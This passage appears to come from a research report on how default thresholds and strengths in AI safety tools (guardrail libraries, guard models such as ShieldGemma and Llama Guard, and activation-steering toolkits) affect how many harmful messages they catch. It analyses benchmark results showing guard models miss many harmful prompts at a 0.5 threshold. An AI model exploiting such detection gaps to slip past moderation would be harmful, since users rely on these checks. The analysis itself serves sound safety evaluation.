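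Copying an example can override a default. MLflow lists 0.5 as the default threshold for its toxic-language check, but some of its examples set 0.7, so a developer who copies one gets a more lenient check than the default. Xu and colleagues counted any setting that differed from the default as changed, so the copied 0.7 would count as a deliberate adjustment. Copying can also change the action, since the longer Guardrails AI example sets it to an exception where the page lists noop.

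Upgrades also affect defaults and copied examples differently. When Guardrails AI changed its default action, developers who had left the action unset could get the new behaviour just by upgrading. A value that a developer has pasted into a configuration file stays there after an upgrade, even if the maker later publishes a better one. So far this hasn't mattered for NeMo Guardrails, because an older version of the tutorial, NVIDIA's *Using Jailbreak Detection Heuristics*, has the same two thresholds. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* repeats them in a general example of how to lay out a configuration file, without explaining what they do.

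### Counting changes in public code

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often developers change these values. Download figures show only that people install the libraries, not whether they change the settings. According to pepy.tech's *nemoguardrails*, NeMo Guardrails had 479,164 downloads in a recent 30-day period. That number includes downloads by automated test systems, which may reinstall a package many times a day.

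Public code could partly show how often developers keep the default thresholds. A researcher could search open repositories for NeMo configuration files that turn on the perplexity checks, and count how many use the default of 89.79. Hardly anyone would arrive at that number by tuning, so a file that contains it almost certainly copies NVIDIA's default. A file with 0.5 or 0.7 for another library is harder to interpret, since a developer might choose a round number after testing. The researcher would also have to count files that turn on the checks but leave out the thresholds, because those run at the default too.

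Such a count would miss private code, which probably includes most commercial products and most of the traffic. It would also include many tutorials, student projects and copies of NVIDIA's own repository, which don't serve customers and gave their authors little reason to tune anything. Both problems would probably make defaults look more common than they are in products with many users. A large company with labelled data and a content moderation team is more likely to tune its thresholds and less likely to publish them.

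If developers treat these libraries as they treat other software, they probably leave most thresholds unchanged. They may be especially likely to keep a value such as 89.79, because its two decimal places make it look carefully optimised.

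## How far do guard models fall short at their standard threshold?

Guard models usually run at a threshold of 0.5. At that threshold, Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard miss many harmful messages that a lower threshold would catch. Whether a lower threshold would be better depends on how many harmless messages it would block.

### Where 0.5 comes from

ShieldGemma is a family of guard models that Google released in 2024. The mozilla.ai documentation page *ShieldGemma* describes how a guardrail library turns the model's output into a score. The developer writes a policy, such as a rule against harassment. The library inserts the policy and the user's message into a template, and the model must start its answer with "Yes" if the message violates the policy or "No" if it doesn't. The library then computes the probability of "Yes" from the raw values z of the two words, as Liu and colleagues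 did with "safe" and "unsafe". The message passes if this probability is below the threshold, which is 0.5 by default.

The probability depends only on the gap between the two raw values, so a threshold t flags a message when

z(Yes) − z(No) ≥ ln(t / (1 − t))

At t = 0.5 the right-hand side is zero, so the library flags the message whenever "Yes" is more likely than "No", the same result as if the model had written its answer. At t = 0.1 the right-hand side is about −2.2, so the library flags the message unless "No" is more than nine times as likely as "Yes".

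*Safety Game* (2025), which tests ways of choosing among a model's possible answers, gives Llama Guard's default threshold as 0.5. *SEA-SafeguardBench* traces this convention to the papers that introduced the guard models Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard, and argues that 0.5 is often a poor choice.

Google's *Model Page* for ShieldGemma gives its main results as "Optimal F1", the F1 at the best threshold, rather than the F1 at 0.5. The Japanese version, *モデルページ*, lists 0.812 for the model with 2 billion parameters (2B) and 0.821 for the 9B model on a set of moderation examples from OpenAI. It lists GPT-4 at 0.705 and WildGuard at 0.721 on the same examples, but omits the area under the precision-recall curve for both, which it gives for ShieldGemma. GPT-4 and WildGuard probably returned only a verdict, without a score. If so, ShieldGemma is the only one of the three whose F1 benefits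 from choosing the best threshold.

*ShieldGemma* (2024) leads with a 10.8% advantage over Llama Guard in area under the precision-recall curve. Neither this figure nor the optimal F1 measures how well the model performs at the standard threshold of 0.5. Google does expect developers to adjust the threshold, at least for its later image classifier. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) calls being able to do so crucial because applications differ in how much risk they tolerate.

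### Eight languages at one threshold

*SEA-SafeguardBench* covers English and seven languages of Southeast Asia: Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. It contains 13,830 prompts and 7,810 responses in three parts. For the first, general part, the researchers took 600 prompts and their responses from three English test sets, and native speakers corrected machine translations of them. For the second, native speakers wrote harmless and harmful prompts about local subjects such as festivals and public figures. The prompts in the third ask for content that encourages people to break local norms. The researchers tested 20 models and four commercial services.

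The researchers varied the threshold for three of the models. F1 peaked at around 0.1 for both ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, then fell as the threshold rose. Gemma-3 27B, a general chat model instructed to classify messages, flagged too many of them at every threshold, and its F1 hardly changed.

The researchers plot these results as curves and don't print the F1 at each peak. Their tables give F1 and the false positive rate, presumably at a threshold of 0.5. In the general part, 349 of the 600 prompts are harmful, so readers can also calculate recall.

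| Model | Language | F1 | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | English | 0.84 | 79% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Burmese | 0.69 | 57% | 11% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | English | 0.69 | 57% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Burmese | 0.33 | 21% | 8% |
| Gemma-3 27B | English | 0.85 | 97% | 44% |
| Gemma-3 27B | Burmese | 0.78 | 97% | 71% |

The Burmese prompts are translations of the English ones, with the same labels, but ShieldGemma 9B caught 200 harmful prompts in English and only 72 in Burmese. Gemma-3 27B's recall stayed at 97%, but it flagged 71% of the harmless Burmese prompts, so the same threshold correction would not suit both models.

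F1 is a lenient measure on this test. A filter that flagged all 600 prompts would score 0.74, more than ShieldGemma 9B in either language. When over half the messages are harmful, F1 favours a low threshold, which partly explains the peak near 0.1. But Llama Guard's scores also seem to be much too low for many harmful prompts. Lipton and colleagues proved that for calibrated scores, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the maximum F1. Llama Guard already reaches an F1 of 0.84 in English, so its best threshold there would be at least 0.42, not near 0.1, if its scores were calibrated.

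The gap between the default and the best threshold is larger on the locally written prompts. The next table gives averages for their English versions, half of which are harmful.

| Model | F1 as reported | Recall | False positive rate | Best possible F1 is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.23 | 13% | 0.1% | 0.84 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.69 | 54% | 0.9% | 0.87 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 0.1% | 0.87 |
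| Gemma-3 27B | 0.92 | 88% | 3.2% | 0.92 |

For the first three models, the last column follows from the area under the precision-recall curve. Suppose that F1 never exceeded some value f at any threshold. At any recall r above f/2, precision would then be at most

f × r / (2r − f)

and this limits the area under the curve. ShieldGemma 2B has an area of 0.958, which would be impossible if its best F1 were below 0.84. The model therefore ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones very well, yet at the reported threshold it misses 87% of them. For Gemma-3 27B, the reported F1 is already higher than the minimum that this method gives.

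The peaks are also upper limits on what tuning could achieve, because they use the threshold that works best on the test prompts, chosen separately for each of seven countries. A developer would have to choose a threshold using other labelled examples and would usually do a little worse.

Changing the threshold would not fix some failures. In the general part, OpenAI's moderation service caught none of the harmful Burmese prompts. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.583, almost exactly what random scores would give. Random scores give an area equal to the share of prompts that are harmful.

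A threshold also cannot settle what counts as harmful. The benchmark has a "sensitive" label for content that may upset some people without harming anyone, such as a letter to the King of Thailand criticising the government. The researchers count sensitive prompts as safe but sensitive responses as harmful. The three models whose scores they examined tended to rate such content as clearly safe or clearly harmful, so a small change of threshold would not reclassify most of it.

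### Why one threshold does not carry over

If scores were calibrated everywhere, a score of 0.3 would mean the same thing in every language and for every kind of input, and a developer could reuse a threshold as long as errors did the same harm. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far guard models are from this. It tested inputs in unfamiliar formats and under unfamiliar policies, but did not compare languages.

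On eight tests with ordinary prompts and responses, the smallest Qwen3Guard model (0.6B) had an expected calibration error of between 2 and 9 percentage points. The researchers then tested it on three benchmarks with inputs unlike its training data. ATBench contains logs of AI agents' actions, while PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench test whether a model can tell if behaviour breaks a policy supplied with the input. They also trained a new version, UniGuard, on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten in several forms, such as a prompt, a conversation and an agent's log.

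| Test | Qwen3Guard 0.6B: F1 | Qwen3Guard 0.6B: calibration error | UniGuard 0.6B: F1 | UniGuard 0.6B: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 0.10 | 49 points | 0.66 | 8 points |
| PolicyGuardBench | 0.04 | 41 points | 0.65 | 10 points |
| DynaBench | 0.57 | 40 points | 0.75 | 6 points |

Every publicly available guard model in the comparison had an error above 30 points on at least one of these tests. A threshold that a developer had carefully tuned on chat messages could therefore be badly wrong once the product began to run agents.

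Better calibration doesn't by itself improve verdicts at 0.5. Temperature scaling, a common remedy for miscalibration, divides the model's two raw values by the same positive constant, chosen on labelled data. The larger value stays larger, so the verdict at 0.5 doesn't change. When Pham and colleagues trained UniGuard without its penalty for miscalibration, the calibration error rose by 18 to 28 points, but F1 barely changed.

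Calibration matters more to developers who use other thresholds, such as those who send uncertain cases to a person. With the penalty, UniGuard classified 73% to 78% of cases confidently enough to need no human review, compared with 34% to 42% without it.

Thresholds can differ just as much within a single product. *PGuard* (2026) presents a guard for models that handle both images and text, and lists thresholds calibrated separately for each category of harm, from 10% to 99%. In one version of the guard, the thresholds for four kinds of hateful user message are 66%, 59%, 10% and 18%. In another version, built on the same language model, they are 73%, 24%, 10% and 10%. A developer who copied the second threshold from one version to the other would be off by 35 percentage points.

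The best threshold can also be above 0.5. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) trained small classifiers that run on ordinary processors and chose the thresholds with the highest F1 on separate validation data. These were 0.15 for toxic language, 0.18 for personal information, 0.45 for hate speech and 0.68 for all the data combined. For one data set the best threshold was 0.49, so using 0.5 would have done no harm there. The threshold that maximizes F1 can't exceed 0.5 when scores are calibrated, so 0.68 suggests that the combined classifier's scores were too high, the opposite of Llama Guard's problem.

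### Guard models with almost nothing to tune

Some guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, examined one with 3 billion parameters that reads both text and images. It writes about 238 tokens before each verdict, which took around 10 seconds on Na's hardware. In 99.8% of cases, the probability of its verdict was practically zero or one, so moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 or 0.9 could change at most 0.2% of its decisions.

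This matters most to a developer who can accept very few false alarms. When Na limited the false positive rate to 1%, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its recall, so a guard that usually caught 80% of harmful answers would catch about 8%. The recall of OpenAI's jailbreak check with GPT-4.1 mini fell to zero at the same limit.

The scores are probably so extreme because the model has usually reached its answer in its reasoning before it writes its verdict. Running the guard several times and counting the verdicts would take several times as much computation, and it wouldn't give a finer score for most messages because they would get the same verdict every time. When Na generated the reasoning again, only 2.5% of verdicts on text and 7.8% of those on images changed.

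Na's own model, ResponseGuard, calculates a score without reasoning first. It takes 0.07 seconds and has a calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling lowers to 1.5%. Its F1 on harmful responses was 0.773, slightly above the reasoning guard's 0.766, but the reasoning guard did better on prompts. Na doesn't report ResponseGuard's recall at the 1% limit, so the two can't be compared at the setting where the reasoning guard did worst.

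A threshold of 0.5 can be a poor default even when the score is adjustable. ResponseGuard can check an answer after every sentence and cut it off. At 0.5, it interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers, but also 28.5% of harmless ones. Few chatbot operators could accept losing that many harmless answers. Repeated checking makes the problem worse because a long harmless answer has many chances to cross the threshold. At a threshold of 0.56, ResponseGuard still interrupted 94.3% of harmful answers, but Na doesn't report the share of harmless answers it interrupted.

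### Strict and loose modes

Qwen3Guard's scores can depend heavily on whether it runs in strict mode, which counts "controversial" content as unsafe, or loose mode, which counts it as safe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives results for RTP-LX, a test of harmful prompts in many languages. The 4B model's F1 was higher in strict mode for every language or language group listed, by 0.13 to 0.44. The largest gap was between 0.85 in strict mode and 0.41 in loose mode.

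Loose mode did better on another multilingual test. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports average scores of 86.8 in loose mode and 79.6 in strict mode for the same 4B model, and 87.1 and 78.9 for the 8B model. The tests presumably draw the line between harmless and harmful content in different places, so neither mode is the better default for everyone.

When the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* averages its results, it uses whichever mode did better on each benchmark. Developers can't choose this way, because they don't know in advance which mode will suit the messages they receive. *YuFeng-XGuard* lists the two modes separately, so readers can see how each performs.

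Anyone who runs Qwen3Guard on their own computers can read the probabilities behind its words, as *SEA-SafeguardBench* did, and use them to tune the model more finely than its two modes allow. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which presents a competing platform with adjustable sensitivity, argues that the two modes rule out finer tuning because Qwen3Guard returns only text. That is true for developers who receive only the text.

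Those probabilities appear to contain information that the standard verdict leaves out. In the comparison by Lek and colleagues, Qwen3Guard had the best average area under the precision-recall curve, but its average F1 was 82.75, compared with 84.91 for the researchers' own guard, LLaDA-Guard. They attribute their model's lead less to better ranking than to a more usable score. A developer might therefore prefer Qwen3Guard if prepared to tune it, and LLaDA-Guard otherwise.

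### Searching for a configuration automatically

A developer can also have a program search for good settings. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* describes a small test of this with Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open chat model. Four safety instructions could each be on or off, and the filter on the model's answers could be off, "mild" (a threshold of 0.5) or "strict" (0.8), giving 48 configurations. The test ran each one on 50 requests for malware, 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless prompts, and a classifier judged whether the final answers were harmful.

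| Configuration | Malware answers judged harmful | Jailbreak answers judged harmful | Answers to harmless prompts judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions, no filter | 48% | 98% | 42% |
| No instructions, "mild" filter | 44% | 90% | 22% |
| No instructions, "strict" filter | 38% | 90% | 32% |
| Three instructions, "mild" filter | 42% | 90% | 16% |

The study then used an optimisation program, Optuna, to search the same options. Optuna tried 24 configurations on 10 prompts from each set, and the study retested the best five on all 50. The search took about an eighth of the time and found settings about as good as the best of the 48.

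The gains over the starting point were modest, especially against jailbreaks, where the share of harmful answers fell from 98% to 90%, or four fewer out of 50. Some of the differences must be noise, because the "strict" filter appears to have stopped more malware than the "mild" one even though, despite its name, it blocks less. This probably happened because the chat model wrote new answers for each run.

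A more serious problem is that the study used the same classifier to filter answers and to judge whether they were harmful. The "mild" filter replaces every answer that scores 0.5 or more with a fixed refusal. If the judge also used 0.5, any answer it still rated harmful must have been one of those refusals, which the classifier may have rated harmful because it also reads the prompt. The 90% would then consist of attacks that the filter had blocked. The study doesn't give the judge's threshold, but acknowledges that using one classifier for both jobs biases the results. The study shows that an automatic search can be fast, but provides little evidence of how much safety tuning adds.

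### What a lower threshold costs

ShieldGemma 2B has the largest gap in F1 between its default and best thresholds, at least 60 points on the locally written English prompts. The gap is at least 13 points for Llama Guard 3 8B and 18 for ShieldGemma 9B. Changing the threshold barely affects F1 for Gemma-3 27B and the reasoning guard that Na tested.

Lowering a single threshold can raise F1, but it never reduces false alarms. In *Safety Game*'s experiments with Llama Guard, some safe answers scored above 0.1, so a filter with that threshold would have removed them.

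When harmful messages are rare, lowering the threshold can add many more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose that a chatbot receives 10,000 messages, 1% of them harmful, and that Llama Guard performs as it did on the locally written English prompts. At its default threshold, it would catch about 60 of the 100 harmful messages and raise about 10 false alarms. A lower threshold could plausibly give it the same 88% recall and 3.2% false positive rate as Gemma-3 27B, since the two models rank these prompts about equally well. Llama Guard would then catch 88 harmful messages and raise about 317 false alarms.

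Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would raise F1 from 0.74 to 0.92 on the benchmark, where half the prompts are harmful, but reduce it from 0.71 to 0.35 on the chatbot. A company that lowered its threshold because of the benchmark result could therefore end up with a lower F1 in use. On the chatbot, the change would add about 11 false alarms for each additional harmful prompt caught, so it would be worthwhile only if a miss were at least 11 times as bad as a false alarm.

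To reduce both kinds of error, a developer usually has to change how the model scores messages. *SEA-SafeguardBench* did this without training by instructing three general models to consider the norms of the country in question when judging requests for culturally harmful content. For a Gemma model trained on text from Southeast Asia, the area under the precision-recall curve rose by 7.3 points in the region's languages. It fell by 2.7 points for Llama-3.3 70B and by 1.5 for GPT-4o, so the instruction seems to help only a model that already knows the culture. Retraining, as with UniGuard, can achieve more but takes more work. Setting a separate threshold for each language or category can also reduce the totals of both kinds of error, if the single threshold is too high for some languages or categories and too low for others.

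A threshold that catches every harmful message in a test does not guarantee that a classifier will catch every one elsewhere. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three classifiers for toxic text and built a statistical model of how each one represents harmful messages internally. For the classifier based on the language model BERT, only 55% of the modelled distribution lay above the threshold that best balanced missed harmful messages against false alarms. The share was 100% at a threshold low enough to catch every harmful message in the evaluation data. But a stricter mathematical check found gaps in all three classifiers at both thresholds.

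Better detection may also change a chatbot's answers less than the F1 scores suggest, because the chatbot refuses many harmful requests on its own. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, 91.5% of Gemma-3 27B's answers were safe with no guard. Blocking the prompts that Llama Guard 3 flagged raised this to 96.8%, and a guard that classified every prompt correctly would have raised it to 97.4%, only 0.6 percentage points more. Llama Guard seems to have graded some of the answers too, which may make its result look better than it was.

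## Do steering toolkits have a default that works?

Several steering toolkits use a default strength of 1, which can be far too weak for one model and near the limit for another. Steering strength has no fixed range, unlike a guard model's threshold, which always lies between 0 and 1. Even a developer who has never tuned a guard model can therefore tell that a threshold of 0.9 is high.

### Adding a vector to a model's state

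A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, its internal state h. Activation steering adds a vector v, which stands for some trait or concept, to that state:

h′ = h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative one suppresses it (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025, *EasySteer*).

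To make v, developers usually collect pairs of texts that differ only in the concept. Ramp Labs' *How we built Steer, our interpretability playground* describes a vector for expense management made from about 70 pairs. One pair matches a sentence about tracking receipts with a nearly identical sentence about tracking workouts. For each pair, the software takes the difference between the model's states for the two sentences, then averages these differences. With this vector added, the model answered a question about the weather by comparing changing temperatures to reimbursement cycles.

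The effect of a given α depends on the length of h. If v has length 1, an α of 1 changes a state of length 10 by 10%, but a state of length 100 by only 1%. Macrocosmos' *aurelius steering competition*, a guide for contestants, gives a length of about 57,000 at layer 32 of Google's Gemma 3 12B, where the same α would change the state by less than 0.002%. The contest requires vectors of length 1, and the guide puts the useful range of α at roughly 12,000 to 16,000, or 21% to 28% of the state's length. Above about 20,000, the model starts repeating itself. These figures are rough, since the guide also describes values below about 16,000 as mostly having no effect, which covers nearly all of its useful range.

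Many vectors don't have length 1. A vector made by averaging differences keeps the length of that average unless the software rescales it. Without rescaling, an α of 1 adds one average difference, which is a more sensible starting point, but its size relative to h still varies between concepts, layers and models. A forum post, *calibrating activation vectors using norm*, suggests measuring the average length of h at each layer on a few prompts and making α proportional to it. The same setting would then produce the same relative change at every layer, but the developer would still have to choose the size of that change.

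### Too weak, useful and too strong

At low strength, the model answers almost as it would without steering. As the strength rises, the concept appears in the answers, and at some point the text breaks down. When Ramp Labs steered Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B too strongly towards "pizza", it switched to Chinese in the middle of an answer. Gemma 3 27B stayed in English but repeated itself.

*AI Steerability 360*, the paper on IBM's toolkit, shows a similar pattern for a related method that makes a model pay more attention to its instructions. The researchers tried six strengths from 5 to 30 on a small Qwen model. Results were best at about 10 to 15, and at higher strengths the model wrote worse answers and followed its instructions less well. The paper's earlier code example sets the strength to 5, so a developer who copied it would probably get worse results than the method can produce.

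Steered text can also be fluent but badly wrong. In one of *EasySteer*'s demonstrations, a model steered towards happiness has to comfort someone whose dog has died, and it calls the loss "a very special and joyful occasion". The same vector at the same strength might be harmless in a reply about holiday plans. A developer who tested it only on cheerful prompts, or who checked only for gibberish, would miss the problem.

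### A separate search for each concept

Researchers usually search for a good steering strength instead of relying on a default. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on two Gemma 2 models, at two layers of each. They tried to make the model include each of 500 concepts per layer, such as rental equipment or C++ syntax, in its answers to ordinary instructions. GPT-4o mini gave every answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for containing the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

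For each concept and steering method, the researchers tried 14 strengths on ten instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a public test set. They chose the strength that scored best on five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five. Choosing a strength this way for one concept takes 70 answers and 210 ratings, a step that prompting and fine-tuning don't need because they have no strength to set.

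| Method | Strength chosen for each concept | Average score (0 to 2) | Answers rated zero on at least one measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Not needed | 0.894 | At least 10% |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | Not needed | 0.615 | At least 38% |
| Trained steering vector (ReFT-r1) | Yes | 0.543 | At least 45% |
| Average difference (DiffMean) | Yes | 0.239 | At least 76% |
| Sparse autoencoder | Yes | 0.165 | At least 83% |

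The last column follows from the scoring rule. An answer with no zeros scores at least 1, so an average of 0.239 means at most 24% of answers had no zeros. DiffMean is essentially the method Ramp Labs used. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's state into many features, each usable as a steering vector.

Steering therefore lost to prompting even at tuned strengths. *AxBench* plots how the ratings change with strength, but its tables report scores only for the chosen strengths, so they don't apply to someone who skips the search. The answer leaves out the concept if the strength is too low and becomes irrelevant or garbled if it is too high, and either can bring the score to zero. Someone who kept an arbitrary default would probably score below the figures in the tables, while skipping the search wouldn't lower the score of someone who wrote a prompt. The search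 was also rough, since it used only five instructions, and some of the chosen strengths must have scored best by luck.

Rescaling doesn't seem to produce one strength that suits every concept. *AxBench* multiplied each strength by the highest activation recorded for the concept and still found that the best value "varies from concept to concept". The layer also mattered, even after the strength was tuned. DiffMean scored 0.322 at layer 20 of the larger model and 0.158 at layer 31.

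Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got much better results from sparse autoencoders. They tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions for each feature. On several topics, they came close to *AxBench*'s fine-tuning score of about 0.6 for the larger model, where the original sparse autoencoders had scored below 0.2. They present choosing a strength separately for each feature as a departure from *AxBench*, but *AxBench* also describes choosing one separately for each concept.

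The better results probably come more from the choice of features. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to topics using people's tags on Stack Exchange posts, and kept only the best matches. With 100 random features and their existing labels, the scores were mostly similar to *AxBench*'s. If they searched for strengths the same way in both cases, a more thorough search added little by itself, and picking a vector that really represented the concept added a lot. Even so, they describe this kind of steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it less useful in production than in research.

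Their method also differed by fixing a feature at a chosen value instead of adding a vector. With this method, a low value doesn't necessarily have a weak effect. *AxBench* found that small values, like large ones, made the concept more prominent and the answers less relevant.

### One preset for many concepts

Visitors to Ramp Labs' public demonstration could enter any concept, so Ramp Labs tried to avoid searching for new settings each time. It tested a range of strengths on the concept "Ramp", picked a low, a medium and a strong setting, and reused them for every other concept. This failed because a strength that gently steered the model towards one concept could make it incoherent with another. When Ramp Labs replaced Qwen with Gemma 3 27B, Qwen's strengths and layers produced almost unusable answers.

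The company then tested eight sets of layers at five strengths, with four concepts and eight prompts, for a total of 1,280 answers. A language model judged which answers were too broken to use.

| Layers steered in Gemma 3 27B | Strength | Broken answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 spread across the middle of the network | 0.75 | 0% |
| 12 adjacent, middle | 0.75 | 13% |
| 13 adjacent, middle to late | 0.55 | 57% |
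| 12 adjacent, late | 0.55 | 83% |
| 19 adjacent, middle to late | 0.55 | 100% |
| All 38 candidates | 0.35 | 73% |

A default strength is therefore of little use without a default set of layers. At a strength of 0.55, the share of broken answers depended mostly on which layers the vector was added to, and steering all 38 layers broke most answers at a much lower strength. Each row is based on only about 30 answers, so the true rate behind the 0% could be nearly 10%. Ramp Labs says it used the results to choose "a practical default", and doesn't present them as a general rule. The summary table in its write-up also lists a different Gemma model from the one in the text.

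Ramp Labs settled on the five spread-out layers and on separate presets for each model. The medium preset is 0.75 for Gemma and 0.39 for Qwen. Gemma's is higher even though Ramp Labs found it the more sensitive model, probably because the vector is added to 5 of Gemma's layers and 16 of Qwen's. The presets don't solve the problem that some concepts have a stronger effect than others at the same setting. In the company's own example, at a strength of 0.75, "marine biology" overwhelms the model and "absurdism" is barely noticeable, so a visitor who kept Gemma's medium preset could get either result.

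### What the toolkits ship with

The open-source library steering-vectors applies a vector "at full magnitude" unless the developer passes a multiplier, according to its *Basic usage*. Its *Source code for steering_vectors.steering_vector* sets the default multiplier to 1.0 and adds the vector at every layer for which the vector has values. Developers can limit the layers when they make the vector. PSYCTL, a toolkit from Modulabs PersonaLab for steering a model's personality, also has a default strength of 1.0.

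IBM's toolkit does nothing until a developer adds a steering method, because any type of control left out has no effect, according to IBM's *API reference*. The defaults then depend on the method. For contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds an average difference in activations, as Ramp Labs' vector does, *AI Steerability 360* requires the developer to choose the strength and the layer. Its example uses a strength of −10 at layer 15 of Llama 2 7B to make the model less inclined to agree with whatever the user believes. The toolkit can also rescale the vector to length 1, in which case a strength of −10 would have a quite different effect.

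Conditional activation steering (CAST), another method in the same toolkit, steers only when a prompt meets a condition, such as resembling known harmful requests. IBM's *CAST* lists a default strength of 1.0 and a default similarity threshold of 0.5, but the developer has to name the layers. According to the documentation, a higher threshold requires a stronger match, but in the code printed below that description, the default comparison counts the condition as met when the similarity is below the threshold. If a developer wants the model to refuse harmful requests and keeps both defaults, a prompt with a similarity of 0.7 to harmful requests would go through unsteered, while one with 0.1 would trigger the refusal vector. The code prints the similarity and the decision each time, so a developer who reads the output could notice this.

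*EasySteer* has the developer write a configuration for each vector that sets where and how strongly to intervene. It also comes with ready-made vectors and worked examples for eight areas, including refusals and jailbreak resistance. The settings in an example are in effect the default for a developer who uses it on the same model.

Goodfire's Ember was a hosted service that let developers search for features in models such as Llama 3.3 70B and edit them. It is no longer an option for a new product because Goodfire has deprecated its demonstration interface and API for sparse autoencoders, according to a notice dated February 2026 on the company's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*.

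| Toolkit | Strength if the developer sets none | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| steering-vectors | 1.0 | Every layer in the vector |
| AI Steerability 360, CAA | No default; the developer must choose | The developer must choose |
| AI Steerability 360, CAST | 1.0 | The developer must choose |
| EasySteer | Set in the vector's configuration | Set in the vector's configuration |
| Ramp Labs' Steer, Gemma 3 27B | 0.75, if the medium preset is the default | 23, 29, 35, 41 and 47 |

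With a default of 1.0, the software multiplies the steering vector by one and leaves it unchanged. The number does not reflect a decision about how hard to steer. Of the defaults in the table, only Ramp Labs' comes with a description of the tests behind it.

### Does a required choice help?

Nobody seems to have published figures on how many users of these toolkits change the strength, or what they change it to, so the evidence on defaults is weakest for steering. For moderation filters, there are customer complaints and a documented history of changed settings, and research on other software suggests how developers treat a threshold. Steering has no close equivalent in ordinary software. A useful count would have to record the vector, the model and the layers along with the strength, because two developers who both keep 1.0 may be steering with very different force if their vectors differ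 in length.

Requiring a choice prevents people from keeping a default by accident, but it helps only if they have some basis for choosing. In Johnson and Goldstein's organ donation experiment, people who had to choose without a default could consult their own wishes, but few developers have a view on whether α should be 2 or 10. Many will probably copy the nearest example, as with the suggested threshold for OpenAI's jailbreak check. An example such as −10 at layer 15 may not suit their model or their vector, and it could work worse than a mediocre default that the toolkit's makers had tested on that model.

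Developers who have to choose a strength themselves may still be better off than with an untested default of 1.0, because a strength that is too low is harder to notice than one that is too high. A developer who sets it too high sees repetition or stray Chinese within a few prompts and lowers it. But suppose a developer adds a vector meant to make a chatbot refuse dangerous requests, keeps the default of 1.0, which is too low to have any effect, and tries five such requests. The model refuses all five, as it would have done without the vector, and the developer concludes that the steering works. A developer who has to enter a number is more likely to try several and compare the answers, and may then notice that 1 gives the same answers as 0.

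## Should a safety tool be judged at its default or at its best setting?

One tool can win a comparison at default settings and lose the same comparison after tuning. Which result matters more depends partly on how many people tune. Let s be the default share, D a tool's performance at its default and T its performance when tuned. Its average performance in use is then

average = sD + (1 − s)T

Performance here means recall, assuming both settings wrongly flag about the same share of harmless messages. Without that assumption, a tool could score well by flagging nearly everything. F1 doesn't fit the formula because the F1 of two combined groups of messages isn't the average of their separate F1s.

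### What the default share does to a comparison

All the numbers in this example are invented. A filter catches 60% of harmful messages at its default and 90% when tuned, and 90% of its users keep the default:

0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.63

If the maker raises performance at the default by 10 points, the average rises to 0.72. Raising tuned performance by 10 points brings it only to 0.64. If the maker instead made tuning easier, and that cut the default share from 90% to 80%, the average would be 0.66.

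A better classifier usually raises both D and T, so the formula is little help in deciding whether to build one. It is more useful for work that affects only one of the two, such as choosing the default threshold.

Now compare two invented tools, A and B.

| Tool | Default | Tuned | Average if 90% keep the default | Average if 20% keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.755 | 0.79 |

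If s is the share of users who run at the default, A's average is 0.90 − 0.30s and B's is 0.80 − 0.05s. B is therefore better when more than 40% of users run at the default. No vendor has published this share for an AI filter. In other software, it is far above 40% for most settings and far below 40% for a few.

### When a stricter default protects less

Some people turn a tool off or loosen it, as many Claude Code users did with its permission prompts. If w is their share and W is the performance they are left with, the formula becomes

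average = sD + (1 − s − w)T + wW

where W is zero for anyone who has turned the tool off.

Suppose the maker of tool A lowers its default threshold, which raises recall at the default from 0.60 to 0.75 but causes more false alarms. If no one changes their settings in response, average recall rises from 0.63 to 0.765. But if the false alarms lead 18% of all users to switch the filter off, the average falls back to 0.63, and if 25% do, it drops to about 0.58. The stricter default catches less overall if the fraction of users on the default who switch the filter off exceeds 1 − (old D / new D), which is one in five here.

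People reject defaults that go too far. *Testing the Effect of Defaults on the Thermostat Settings of OECD Employees* describes a randomised experiment in an office building in winter. When the researchers cut the default temperature by 1°C, employees' chosen temperature fell by 0.38°C on average. A 2°C cut had a smaller effect, and people who had often adjusted their thermostats before the experiment responded less to the default. Haggag and Paci (2014), in *Default Tips*, studied more than 13 million New York taxi rides and found that suggested tips strongly affected how much passengers gave. But when the card machine suggested higher amounts, more passengers left no card tip. Research Live's *New frontiers* cites a British pension scheme with a default contribution of 12% of salary. Only 25% of employees accepted that rate, and 60% chose a lower one.

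The people in these studies felt the cold or paid the money themselves. Developers don't experience a content filter's false alarms, so they may keep a strict threshold for longer. Permission prompts on a coding agent are more like the thermostat, because they interrupt the developer directly.

### Arguments for testing the default

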